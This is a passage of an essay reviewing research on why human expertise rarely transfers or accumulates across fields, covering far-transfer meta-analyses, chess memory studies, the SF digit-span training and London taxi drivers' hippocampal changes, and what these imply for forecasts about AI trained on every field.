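# Why human expertise stays within one field: limited learning time, limited machinery, and what follows for AI trained on every field

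## The question and three explanations of narrow expertise

Expertise is reliably superior performance on a field's representative tasks, such as choosing chess moves, diagnosing heart disease or drafting contracts. People who have it in one field are usually ordinary in others. A chess grandmaster has no particular advantage in diagnosing patients, and hardly anyone becomes outstanding in three unrelated fields. Psychologists have studied this narrowness for decades, mostly in chess players, musicians, athletes and writers. It now also matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence, because language models learn from experts' writing in every field at once.

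Human expertise is narrow in two ways that people often confuse. First, practice in one field does little for performance in others. This is a lack of *transfer*, psychologists' term for the effect of practice in one field on performance or learning in another. Second, few people master one field after another while keeping their skill in the earlier ones, which is a lack of *accumulation*.

In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala call transfer near when the two fields are closely related (studying algebra to get better at geometry) and far when they are only loosely related (studying algebra to improve in Chinese). With colleagues, they pooled 14 meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and 21,968 participants, of programmes that trained people on working-memory exercises, video games, music or chess. They found near transfer, but the estimates for far transfer were small, from 0.04 to 0.19.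 These fell to between −0.03 and 0.02 once the analysis corrected for publication bias and kept only studies whose comparison group also did some activity. The programmes were fairly short, and the question was whether they raised general ability. Nobody has run a trial to test whether twenty years of practising cardiology makes a person better at contract law. Still, anyone who believes that long practice produces far transfer has to explain why short practice produces almost none.

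A shortage of time explains the lack of accumulation directly: if each field takes a decade, few decades means few fields. It does not explain the lack of transfer. The grandmaster has already put in the hours at chess, and another century of life would not change what those hours did for his medicine. The reason must lie in the subject matter or in the brain. (Some people are good at both chess and medicine, of course, but they may owe both to a good memory, and that is not transfer.)

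### What each explanation predicts

According to the *content explanation*, expert skill is mostly knowledge that is true only of its own field. Chess openings have no bearing on contracts, so any learner, human or machine, must learn the two separately. This is enough to explain the lack of transfer. It explains the lack of accumulation only if time or memory is also limited, because a learner with unlimited time and a perfect memory could keep learning separate fields forever. The content explanation predicts that if a person had 500 healthy years, the tenth unrelated field would take about as much work as the first. For a learner given the material of every field at once, it predicts *coverage*, meaning competence in the fields that the material includes and little in any that it leaves out.

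The *time explanation* is that people master few fields because each takes years and life is short. On this view, the 500-year person should master dozens of fields, and a learner that can get through every field's material in a few months has no reason to stay narrow. The time explanation makes no prediction about fields missing from the material, so it is compatible with the content explanation and complements it naturally.

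The *machinery explanation* is the main rival to the time explanation. Machinery here means everything the learner brings to learning: how much it can store, how fast it learns, how much it can hold in mind at once, and whether it can keep changing. If machinery is what limits people, the 500-year person stops getting broader after a handful of fields, even with centuries left. How broad a learner becomes when given every field at once would depend on its own machinery. Human narrowness would be a result of how brains work, so it would be a poor guide to learners built differently.

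Machinery could cause the levelling off in several ways. The simplest is a limit on *capacity*, the amount a learner can store however much time is available. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) gives a rough range of 10^12 to 10^15 bits for the brain, assuming that each synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, stores one bit. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that a person must learn everything in well under a million hours of experience. To fill even the low estimate in a million hours, a person would have to store nearly 280 bits every second. One bit per synapse is a crude assumption and the usable capacity may be far smaller, but lack of storage does not seem to be what stops people at two fields.

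*Interference* is harder to dismiss. It is a loss in one skill, or in the ability to learn, caused by learning another skill, and it can begin long before storage runs out. The economist Robin Hanson made a prediction of this sort in his first book and recalls it on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He guessed that emulated minds, which are software copies of human brains, would grow fragile with experience, and that after a few subjective centuries their owners would have to replace them with fresh scans of young people. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he argues that systems that adapt to one context, including brains and computer programs, become harder to adapt to another. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had objected that the Linux kernel and the Apache web server have grown more flexible through decades of patching. Hanson replied that such programs last because their core design never had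 to change. Adding content to a design is easy, he argued, but changing the design gets harder as more content depends on it. For the 500-year person, then, much would depend on whether a new field only adds content or requires a new design. The argument is an analogy with software, and no one has yet observed a mind that is centuries old.

### The ten-year rule and the polymaths

The time explanation grew out of research on chess. In 1973 the psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated that a player needs about a decade of intense work to reach grandmaster level, and that a master has spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours on the game. The decade estimate became the *ten-year rule*. K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues later extended the research to medicine, music, mathematics, sport and other fields, as Scientific American's *The Complexity of Greatness* recounts.

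The ten-year figure is an average, and individuals vary widely around it. Ruslan Ponomariov and Peter Leko both said that they took up chess at seven, and they were grandmasters at fourteen. In other fields, a decade may only be enough to enter the field. In *Ten Years to Expertise, Many More to Greatness*, Kaufman and Kaufman studied 215 contemporary fiction writers and found an average of 10.6 years between a writer's first and best publications, again with wide variation.

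Kaufman, Beghetto and colleagues (2010), in *Creativity polymathy*, apply the rule to polymaths, people who do creative work in several fields. They argue that if reaching the highest level in any one field takes at least ten years of preparation on average, it is no surprise that few people do so in more than one field, "or perhaps two or three at most". They add that polymathy may be fairly common below that level. Plenty of professionals are also good amateur cooks, photographers or poets. This fits both the time and the machinery explanations, because a lower standard takes fewer years to reach and leaves less to store and keep separate.

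Kaufman and colleagues also show that polymaths could exist without an all-purpose gift, even if skills were wholly separate. They imagine handing out a thousand flags in each of four colours at random among a hundred people. Most people end up with a mixture, and a few end up with dozens of every colour, although holding red flags doesn't make anyone more likely to get blue ones. In the same way, a person can be good at mathematics and tennis without the two having any skill in common. The data Kaufman and colleagues review favour separate skills, at least for everyday creativity. One set of 13 correlations between people's creativity in writing stories and in making art averaged 0.109, which accounts for little more than one percent of the variation. But questionnaires in which people rate their own creativity do show a general factor, and they treat the matter as open.

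The flags also show a weakness in the argument from time. Suppose one person in a thousand reaches the top of any given field, and success in one field is unrelated to success in another. Then only one person in a million would reach the top of two particular fields, even if nobody were short of time. The rarity of such people alone therefore cannot show that the ten-year rule holds people back. People who had the years and used them would be better evidence. Kaufman and colleagues describe a path they call successive polymathy, in which someone spends years becoming a creative software developer, then starts again in an unrelated field and puts in the years there too.

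### Why time and machinery are hard to separate

It is tempting to treat time and machinery as opposites and ask which one is to blame. But the time a field takes is not a property of the field alone:

time needed = material to learn ÷ learning rate

The time needed to learn a field depends on how much material the field contains and how fast the learner's machinery lets them learn it. In this sense, "life is too short for four fields" and "people learn too slowly for four fields" describe the same limit.

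The rate varies a great deal, at least in chess. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, collected practice histories from 104 Argentinian players. The 34 whose path to master level they could trace had needed 11,053 hours on average, but the fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608. Some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. Players estimated their hours from memory, but errors of recall are unlikely to produce an eightfold gap. David Hambrick and colleagues, in work summarised by the British Psychological Society, conclude that some normally functioning people may never reach expert level in certain fields however much they practise. If so, a longer life would not help those people in those fields. Hambrick and colleagues also report that working memory, the capacity to hold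 and use information over a few seconds, correlates with elite performance even after allowing for practice.

On the other side, a well-known 2023 study by Koedinger and colleagues, using 27 datasets on nearly 7,000 students, found that students differ widely in what they know at the start but hardly at all in how fast they improve. A student at the 25th percentile for learning rate needed about eight practice attempts to reach 80% accuracy on a typical skill, and one at the 75th needed about seven. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) refitted the same statistical model to 26 of those datasets. One version kept only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. Another separated short runs of practice from long ones in the nine datasets that allowed it. The estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118% in one version and several-fold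 in the other, while the spread in starting knowledge barely changed. How uniform learning rates appear therefore depends partly on which attempts the analyst counts. Even a uniform rate over eight attempts at a school exercise would be weak evidence about how fast people improve after ten thousand hours of chess.

The rate of learning may also change within a life. In Gobet and Campitelli's sample, about one in four players who took up chess seriously by the age of twelve reached international level, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. The link between early starting and skill remained after they controlled for hours of practice. Only twelve players had reached that level, so the exact odds are unreliable. But if learning does get harder with age, a person would not learn ten times as much in 500 years as in fifty, unless "healthy" includes keeping a young person's ability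 to learn.

### A lifetime budget

A worked example shows how the pieces interact. The figures are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that a field takes 10,000 hours to master, that a person can practise 1,000 hours a year, and that each mastered field then needs 150 hours a year of upkeep to stop it fading. With *k* fields already mastered, the next one takes

10,000 ÷ (1,000 − 150 × *k*) years.

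The first field takes 10 years. The second takes nearly 12, because only 850 hours a year remain for it, and the third takes a little over 14, so three fields take about 36 years. The fourth takes another 18, so a person who began at fifteen would finish it at about sixty-nine.

| Change to the example | Years to three fields | Years to four fields | Most fields kept up at once |
|---|---|---|---|
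| None | 36 | 54 | 6 |
| Transfer saves 30% of the hours on every field after the first | 28 | 41 | 6 |
| Learning is twice as fast | 18 | 27 | 6 |
| Learning is half as fast | 72 | 108 | 6 |
| Mastered fields need no upkeep | 30 | 40 | No limit |

Moderate transfer brings the fourth field within a long career, and so does faster learning. Real differences between people could matter even more. Someone who mastered every field at the pace of the fastest Argentinian master would have six in 36 years, while someone at the pace of the slowest would finish the second after 51. (The chess study did not test whether quick chess learners are quick at other things.)

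For the 500-year person, the last column matters most. Keeping up six fields takes 900 hours a year. The person completes the sixth after about 119 years and can never add a seventh that lasts, however many more centuries they live. Without upkeep, the same person would master fifty fields. Upkeep is needed because people forget, and forgetting is a limit of the machinery. So even if we count only hours, we should expect dozens of fields only if old skills take little time to maintain.

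### Learners with a different budget

This budget differs in several ways for artificial neural networks. A language model is a very large network that stores what it has learned in its *parameters*, adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from very many sources, and each error leads to small adjustments of the parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later training usually includes *reinforcement learning*, in which developers score the model's own attempts at a task and make the successful ones more likely. The model uses the same set of parameters for cardiology, contract law and chess.

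Griffiths names three limits on human minds: time, computation and communication. A person has one lifetime of experience and one brain of fixed power, and cannot copy its contents into another brain. These limits need not constrain machines in the same way. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on more text than a person could speak in 5,000 years without a break, and developers can copy what one system has learned directly into another. But a language model differs from a person in its machinery as well as its learning time, so its breadth cannot by itself show whether limited time or limited machinery keeps human expertise narrow.

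The answer matters because people use human specialists to predict what AI will be like, including in arguments about its risks. If human expertise is narrow mainly because lives are short, the lack of people who are expert in everything is no evidence against an AI that is. If the main reason is limited machinery, forecasters need to know whether fields compete for capacity within a network and whether a larger network reduces that competition. The content explanation applies to machines as much as to people. Where it holds, forecasters have to check what training material exists for each field, and a model's skill at mathematics is weak evidence of its skill in fields remote from mathematics.

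## Chess masters and the limits of a trained memory

Much of the evidence on why expert skill stays in one field comes from chess. Ratings measure players' strength precisely, and psychologists can easily alter a position to make it less like real chess. They can therefore test whether masters have an unusually good memory in general or rely on knowledge of chess, since the masters' advantage in recall should shrink as positions become less familiar only if it depends on that knowledge.

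### Five seconds at the board

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, but better ones. He also found that masters could reconstruct a new position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. For positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four.

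Chase and Simon then moved the pieces to random squares. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players recalled fewer pieces than the beginner had recalled from real games. If the advantage had come from a better all-round memory, the master would have kept it on the random boards too.

To find out what the master was remembering, Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed the gaps between placing one piece and the next. Players put down some pieces in quick bursts, separated by pauses of more than two seconds. Pieces within a burst usually defended each other, stood side by side or were of the same colour and type. Pieces on either side of a pause were related in these ways about as often as chance would predict. Chase and Simon concluded that each burst was a *chunk*, a familiar pattern that the player keeps in long-term memory and recognises as a single unit. More than three-quarters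 of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled-king positions or clusters of pieces of one colour.

According to their *chunking theory*, everyone's short-term memory holds only a handful of items, but a master's items are larger. A master remembers a castled king and its pawns as one item, while a beginner remembers the pieces separately. The data only partly fitted the theory. The master's first chunk in each position was larger, averaging 3.8 pieces against the beginner's 2.4. But the master also recalled more chunks, nearly eight per position against about five, whereas the theory predicted equal numbers.

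Other psychologists then found that masters lose little of a position if they do a distracting task before rebuilding it, which is hard to explain if they are holding it in short-term memory. Gobet and Simon responded in *Five Seconds or Sixty?* with a revised version called *template theory*, in which chunks that come up very often grow into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the dozen pieces that usually stand on the same squares in a particular opening, and slots for the details that vary. A player can fill a slot in about a quarter of a second, so a master who recognises the opening takes in most of the board at once. Templates are even more specific to chess than chunks are, since each belongs to a particular type of position.

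### A small advantage on scrambled boards

Chess masters remember scrambled boards slightly better than weaker players do, although psychology textbooks took up the finding that their advantage disappears entirely. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw scrambled positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's study, which had only one master. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rank players, recalled about one more piece from a scrambled board and about five more from a real one.

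Chunking theory can explain why masters recall even scrambled boards better than weaker players do. When 25 pieces are scattered at random, a few will happen to form a familiar pattern, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of them. A computer program that had learned chunks from real games also recalled scrambled boards better as it learned more chunks. Better guessing is an unlikely explanation, because masters did not put more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. Masters may also know the board itself better, since they are quicker to say whether a named square is black or white, but this knowledge is also specific to chess.

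In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters tested the explanation more strictly by choosing the pieces at random as well as their squares. An ordinary scrambled board still has the right set of pieces, with one king on each side and no more than two knights of a colour. A rival theory held that masters rely on this, and so predicted that their advantage would vanish if the pieces were random too. Gobet and Waters tested 36 players, from weak club players to grandmasters, on boards that could have three black knights and no white king. Stronger players still recalled slightly more, with a modest correlation of 0.34 between skill and recall. Grandmasters recalled about one and a quarter more pieces than average club players, but as a group they did no better than the masters just below them. Scores on a standard test of visual memory showed no relation to chess skill, so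 a better eye for shapes in general does not seem to explain the stronger players' advantage.

Experts in other fields show the same small advantage. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) covers 55 experiments in which people of different skill levels tried to recall scrambled material from their own field, such as lines of computer code in random order or shuffled notes on a stave. Experts recalled more in 49 of them. In the 28 samples with enough data, the average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. Because all the material came from the experts' own fields, these results don't show whether a programmer who is better at recalling jumbled code is also better at recalling jumbled music.

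### Eighty digits and six consonants

Studies of chess masters are weakened by the fact that nobody tested these people before they took up chess. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, avoided this problem by training someone from the start. They chose a college student, known as SF, whose memory and intelligence were average for a student. An experimenter read random digits aloud, one per second, and SF repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got them right and one digit shorter if he didn't. He practiced for about an hour a day, two to five days a week. At first he could repeat seven digits, like most people, and after more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79.

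The researchers asked SF to describe his thoughts after each trial, so we can follow how he did it. For four days he repeated the digits to himself, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped. SF was a good long-distance runner, and he had begun to hear the digits as running times. He turned 3492, for example, into 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups of digits cannot be times because the seconds would exceed 59, so he later added ages and dates. He remembered 893 as the age of a very old man, 89.3 years. Each group of three or four digits became one meaningful item, tied to something he already knew.

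Running times alone could not have taken SF to 80 digits. If his short-term memory held seven items and each stood for four digits, he would have stopped at 28. In *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, Chase and Ericsson (1979) describe the second half of his method, a *retrieval structure*. Before each list began, SF decided how many groups of four digits to make, how many groups of three would follow, and how to combine these into larger groups. To recall the list, he worked through this plan from the top and looked up the running time at each place. A second student invented an elaborate code based on dates and times of day but never made such a plan. She got stuck at about 18 digits and eventually gave up.

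Two experiments confirmed that SF's span depended on coding digits as running times. In *Skilled Memory* (1980), Chase and Ericsson gave him lists that contained no possible running times, before he had begun to code digits as ages too. His span on the first lists fell almost to its level before training. He recovered somewhat during the session by converting impossible times into possible ones, for instance by remembering 564 as 6:04. A few days later they gave him lists made up entirely of running times, and his span rose by 27 percent.

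After three months of practice with digits, he switched to consonants and could recall about six. He had coded digits as running times, such as a time for the mile, and had no similar code for consonants. His plan for dividing up a list could in principle have worked for letters too, but it was little help when he could not turn four letters into one item. His short-term memory had not grown. Even with digits, he never coded more than five as one item or kept more than six in mind by repeating them.

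The letter test took a single session, so it measured whether SF's training helped him recall letters immediately, but not whether it would help him learn to recall more of them with practice. He might have needed fewer than 230 hours to reach 80 letters, because he already knew that he would need a code and a plan. Some support for this idea comes from another runner, whom Chase and Ericsson taught SF's system from the beginning. After about 75 hours, he was ahead of where SF had been at that stage. Knowing the method saved him the time SF had spent inventing it, although he used it on the same material as SF.

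In another study, *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two young adults with average memories also learned to recall 80 to 90 digits, so SF was not an anomaly.

SF's story includes one clear case of transfer, from running to digits. He had learned race times as an athlete, years before anyone read him a list of numbers. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had proposed that practice carries over from one activity to another only as far as the two have elements in common. Running and memorising digits have an element in common because race times are strings of digits. The content explanation makes the same prediction. How far apart two fields are depends on how much of the knowledge in one is usable in the other, which their names alone may not show.

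### Whether training makes people better at other things

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on tests of general cognitive ability than people who do not play, and trained musicians also do well on such tests. This has encouraged some schools to teach chess, hoping to improve children's mathematics. But clever children may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it. To find out whether chess itself improves ability, researchers have to teach it to some children and not to others.

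Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of such experiments on chess, music and working memory training to measure the effects on school subjects and on cognitive abilities such as reasoning and memory. In some experiments the comparison group had no special activity (a passive control). In others it did a different new and interesting activity (an active control), which allows for the boost that children may get from novelty or from expecting to improve.

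| Training | All experiments | Passive control | Active control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not reported | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The figures are differences in standard deviations between the trained children and the comparison group. Only one of the chess experiments had an active control group, so chess may be less useful than its figure suggests. Many of the music and working-memory experiments had one, and in those most of the benefit disappears. The remaining effects are too small to distinguish from zero, though the margins of error allow for a true effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Near transfer remained much larger. Children who trained their working memory improved on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations more than active controls. Gobet and Sala's wider pooling gives similar results,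 but it is not an independent check because it comes from the same two psychologists.

Chunking theory explains why there should be so little transfer between fields. Sala and Gobet (2017) argue in *Far Transfer* that experts retrieve their knowledge by recognising patterns. A well-timed sacrifice may work in both chess and business, but a manager never sees the arrangement of pieces that brings the idea to a chess player's mind. The player's knowledge doesn't transfer because nothing in the new field prompts the player to recall it. This is a stronger claim than that the facts of two fields differ, because it implies that even a principle that is true in both may have to be learned twice.

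### How long it should take to learn 50,000 chunks

If chess skill consists largely of stored patterns, one can estimate how long the storing takes. Gobet and Simon give 50,000 chunks as a first estimate for an expert. They also use a figure of eight seconds to store a new chunk in long-term memory, which comes from an older computer model of how people learn verbal material. The calculation is then

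50,000 chunks × 8 seconds = 400,000 seconds, or about 111 hours.

The number of chunks is uncertain. Gobet and Waters had a program learn chunks from about 50,000 positions in masters' games. They stopped it at different numbers of chunks and looked for the numbers at which it recalled real positions about as well as their human players.

| Number of chunks | Where the number comes from | Hours to store them |
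|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Program that recalled about as much as masters and experts | 33 |
| 50,000 | First estimate for an expert | 111 |
| 300,000 | Program that recalled about as much as grandmasters | 667 |

Masters report far more practice than this. Gobet and Campitelli's Argentinian masters averaged 11,053 hours, a hundred times as long as it takes to store 50,000 chunks at eight seconds each. *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess* gives an average of 27,929 hours for international masters, the rank below grandmaster. Storing even 300,000 chunks would take only about 2 percent of that time. The eight-second figure could easily be wrong, but even at 80 seconds each, 50,000 chunks would take only a tenth of the Argentinian masters' average.

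So players must spend most of the time on something other than storing each pattern once. They probably spend part of it finding the patterns. In a long game, a player may spend hours on a few dozen positions, most of them full of patterns they already know. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a person who studied each of the program's 50,000 positions for a minute would finish in 833 hours. The calculation also assumes that players never forget a pattern, but real players must forget many and have to learn them several times.

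A player also has to know what to do after recognising a pattern. The chunks have to lead to good moves, and the player has to work out what happens after those moves. Gobet and Waters mention a version of their program that picks its moves by recognising patterns, and it plays weak chess, so a program that recalls positions like a grandmaster still falls well short of a grandmaster's skill.

SF's practice also suggests that speed matters. He developed most of his code within the first 100 hours. In the last 50 hours or so before the 1979 report, he made no real changes to the code or the plan, but his span kept rising. Chase and Ericsson attributed this partly to his becoming faster and more reliable at using what he already had. If the same is true of chess, masters spend much of their decade of practice using the same knowledge repeatedly until they can recall it immediately.

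These explanations affect the argument from limited learning time because they imply different uses of practice hours. A learner who could go through a library of games in a day would save the time that people spend finding patterns. It would save much less if each pattern needed thousands of repetitions, unless it could do those quickly too. Neither the chess studies nor the digit study measured how much time went to finding patterns and how much to repeating them.

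### What practice leaves unexplained

People also differ in how much they learn from an hour of practice, though Ericsson and his colleagues argued that these differences are small. In their view, a healthy person's performance is limited by how much *deliberate practice* they have done, meaning effortful work designed to improve particular aspects of performance. Talent might help a beginner, but enough practice would make up for the lack of it. If this were right, the number of fields a person could master would depend almost entirely on how many hours they could practice.

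Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2015), in *Rethinking Expertise*, rejected this view. They agreed that practice causes much of the improvement and that nobody becomes an expert without it. But a meta-analysis of 88 studies found that differences in deliberate practice accounted for only 26 percent of the variation in performance in games, 21 percent in music, 18 percent in sport, 4 percent in education and 1 percent in professions. Bainbridge (2014), in *10,000 hours to genius theory questioned*, reports that Hambrick and colleagues put the figure for chess alone at 34 percent, based on six studies with more than a thousand players. Even Simon and Chase, whose work gave rise to the ten-year rule, accepted that practice interacts with talent, according to Chang and Lane (2018) in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master*.

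These percentages describe differences between people, so they would be low in a group whose members had all practised for about the same time, even if every member owed all their skill to practice. Players also estimate their hours from memory, which obscures the connection between practice and skill. The two-thirds of the variation in chess that practice leaves unexplained includes the effects of starting age, good teaching and luck, so it cannot all be talent.

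Some of chess skill does seem to be general ability. Sala and Gobet cite a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new kinds of problem. They also report that stronger players tend to have better working memory and to process information faster. Gobet and Simon had said in 1996 that no such link existed, but they relied on a few older studies. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in skill, so a player's intelligence is a poor guide to their rating.

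Learning chess does not appear to raise intelligence, so intelligence probably helps people learn chess faster. Another possibility is that people who improve quickly enjoy the game more and become better players because they practise more. Intelligence also predicts success at school and at work, so a person who learns chess quickly will probably learn many other things fairly quickly too.

Chess offers little evidence on whether a person's memory ever fills up, because the patterns a player memorizes take up little space. With twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares, it takes about 9.6 bits to record which piece stands where, or 48 bits for a chunk of five pieces. A grandmaster's 300,000 chunks would come to about 14 million bits, while even the lowest of the rough estimates for the brain's storage is 10^12 bits. The brain surely uses more space than this, since it also has to store what each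 pattern means. But even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, chess would take up less than 2 percent of that lowest estimate.

The case for the content explanation is much stronger. Chess masters lose most of their advantage when the pieces are arranged randomly, SF lost his when he had to remember letters instead of digits, and teaching children chess does little for their other abilities. But these findings only concern whether a skill helps with other tasks. To learn whether a second skill would weaken the first, Chase and Ericsson would have had to train SF on letters for another 250 hours and then retest him on digits. They gave him only one session with consonants, and he did about as well as anyone else. Learning to remember digits had not obviously made him worse with letters, though he had no special skill with letters to lose.

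## London taxi drivers and the cost of knowing a city

The best-known human evidence for the machinery explanation comes from London taxi drivers, who must memorise an enormous map to get a licence. The neuroscientist Eleanor Maguire and her colleagues at University College London found that licensed drivers are worse than other people at learning certain new things. If learning the map caused this, expertise can use up some of a person's ability to learn, and a longer life would not fully solve the problem.

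The map, which drivers call "the Knowledge", covers about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station, plus thousands of places of interest. It usually takes three to four years to learn, and only about half of trainees qualify. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, followed a group of trainees through the course. Those who qualified were 38 years old on average and studied for about 35 hours a week over 39 months, or roughly 5,800 hours in total. That is about half of what the Argentinian chess masters needed. Taxi drivers have average IQs and learn the Knowledge as adults, whereas many musicians and chess players start in childhood, when their brains are still developing.

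In a study published in 2000, Maguire and her colleagues compared brain scans of London taxi drivers with those of other people. They focused on the *hippocampus*, a structure deep in each side of the brain that people need to form new memories and find their way around. The drivers had more grey matter (tissue rich in the bodies of nerve cells) at the back of the hippocampus and less at the front. The longer they had been driving, the stronger the pattern.

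To test whether years of driving in traffic could explain the result, Maguire, Katherine Woollett and Hugo Spiers compared taxi drivers with bus drivers, who had driven for as long and under similar stress but followed fixed routes. They report in *London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (2006) that the taxi drivers had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus and less at the front, and that these volumes varied with years of experience only in taxi drivers. The taxi drivers were also worse at learning new visual and spatial material.

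### What the drivers learn less well

Woollett and Maguire (2009), in *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, gave 20 taxi drivers and 20 other men of similar age, schooling and IQ about five hours of tests. In one test, the men studied 16 pictures of objects on a board for a minute, then tried to put each picture back in its place. They repeated this until they got all 16 right. In another, they copied an intricate line drawing and redrew it from memory half an hour later.

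| Test | Taxi drivers | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two London landmarks is closer to a third (out of 10) | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Rounds needed to learn the places of 16 objects | 4.0 | 2.95 |
| Objects put back correctly after half an hour (out of 16) | 9.4 | 10.85 |
| Word pairs recalled after half an hour (scaled score) | 10.75 | 12.1 |
| Complex figure redrawn after half an hour (out of 36) | 19.7 | 24.85 |

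The drivers did as well as the others on tests of attention, working memory and reasoning. They were just as good at recognising faces, words and unfamiliar buildings, and at recalling short stories. But they scored lower on the tests with the figure and the objects, by about a standard deviation or more, which is a large difference. With 22 memory measures, one or two would probably differ by chance, but these results recurred. Taxi drivers had already recalled the figure poorly in the bus-driver study.

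Woollett and Maguire suspected that the drivers had trouble linking any two things they could picture, since the word pairs were easy to visualise. Woollett tested this on 20 new drivers and 18 other men for her doctoral thesis, *Plasticity in the Human Hippocampus* (2010). The drivers had no trouble learning to pair pictures with pictures, names with faces or sounds with objects. This time they did as well as the other men on the original word pairs. But they again took longer to learn where objects belonged, and forgot more of the places afterwards. Woollett concluded that the weakness is specific to linking things with locations.

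The evidence on words is less clear than she suggests. She also tested both groups on pairs of abstract words, such as "advice" and "decrease", and reports no significant difference. But in her table, the drivers recalled 4.2 of the eight pairs after a delay, and the other men recalled 5.55. Relative to the spread of scores, that gap is as large as the one for objects. Unless the table contains an error, the drivers may have some trouble with words too.

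### A strange town and a rebuilt London

*The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* (Woollett and Maguire, 2010) used a task closer to taxi driving than placing pictures on a board. The same 20 drivers and 18 other men watched a film of just under five minutes four times. It showed two overlapping walks through Blackrock, a town near Dublin that none of them knew.

Both groups were equally good at recognising scenes from the town and judging which landmarks were closest together. But the drivers were better at putting landmarks in the order a walker would pass them. They also drew much better maps, with an average of nine of the town's 16 stretches of road, compared with between five and six for the other men. Most of the drivers' maps showed how the two walks fitted together, while the other men tended to remember the walks separately.

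The drivers then learned a partly fictional area of London. Woollett and Maguire joined photographs of real London streets to photographs of Bath, which has similar architecture, and told the drivers that part of the area had been rebuilt after some buildings collapsed. Again there were two overlapping walks and four viewings.

| Share of the area that drivers put on their maps | Blackrock | New part of London |
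|---|---|---|
| Stretches of road | 57% | 34% |
| Road junctions | 54% | 32% |
| Landmarks | 43% | 29% |

The drivers recognised photographs of the new streets about as well as those of Blackrock, so they had learned what the streets looked like, but they had difficulty connecting them to the rest of the city. Three main junctions joined the new streets to the old ones, and on average the drivers remembered one. "I couldn't link the old with the new," one driver said. Several compared the experience to the opening of Canary Wharf, a business district that had taken them a long time to learn.

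These results show near transfer and interference in the same people. The drivers had learned to notice how routes join up, which was as useful in Blackrock as in London. Their knowledge of particular London streets neither helped nor harmed them in Blackrock, but it did harm them in the rebuilt area, because a driver who saw a familiar corner expected the street that follows it in the real city. Woollett and Maguire compare this to the *Einstellung effect*, in which people who have learned one way of solving a type of problem keep using it on similar problems that need a different solution.

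Only drivers took the London test, because nobody else knew the city well enough for a fair comparison. The experiment therefore shows that drivers learned an unfamiliar town better than a changed version of their own city, but not that they learn new parts of London worse than other people do. Some of the difference might come from the materials, since Blackrock was shown as a film and London as a series of still photographs.

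The result bears on Hanson's distinction between adding content to a system and changing the design beneath it. Learning Blackrock added a town to what the drivers knew, while learning a rebuilt part of London meant changing a map they used every day. A cardiologist who takes up contract law is also adding content, because nothing in contract law contradicts what she knows about hearts. She may have to change what she already knows when a new treatment replaces one she has used for twenty years. Such interference would make it harder for experts to keep up with changes in their own field, but it gives little reason to expect trouble learning an unrelated one.

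### Before and after the Knowledge

Comparing drivers with other people cannot show whether learning London changed them or whether unusual people become taxi drivers. To settle this in the 2011 study, Woollett and Maguire scanned and tested 79 trainees at the start of their training, along with 31 men who were not training. Three to four years later, they retested 39 trainees who had qualified, 20 who had not, and all 31 non-trainees.

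The groups' brains had not differed measurably at the start. By the end, grey matter at the back of the hippocampus had increased only in the men who qualified. This is good evidence that learning the map changes the brain. Predisposition may also play a part, because the trainees who failed may have had brains less able to change. But they had also studied for only half as many hours a week, which could explain the difference by itself. The front of the hippocampus had not shrunk in anyone. Woollett and Maguire suggest that it shrinks later, in response to growth at the back.

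The evidence that training harmed memory is much weaker. After training, the newly qualified drivers redrew a complex figure significantly worse than the men who had not trained. But Woollett's thesis also gives the scores from before training, and most of the gap already existed then.

| Figure redrawn after half an hour (out of 36) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees who qualified | 22.4 | 21.9 |
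| Trainees who did not qualify | 23.4 | 22.6 |
| Men who did not train | 25.0 | 25.8 |

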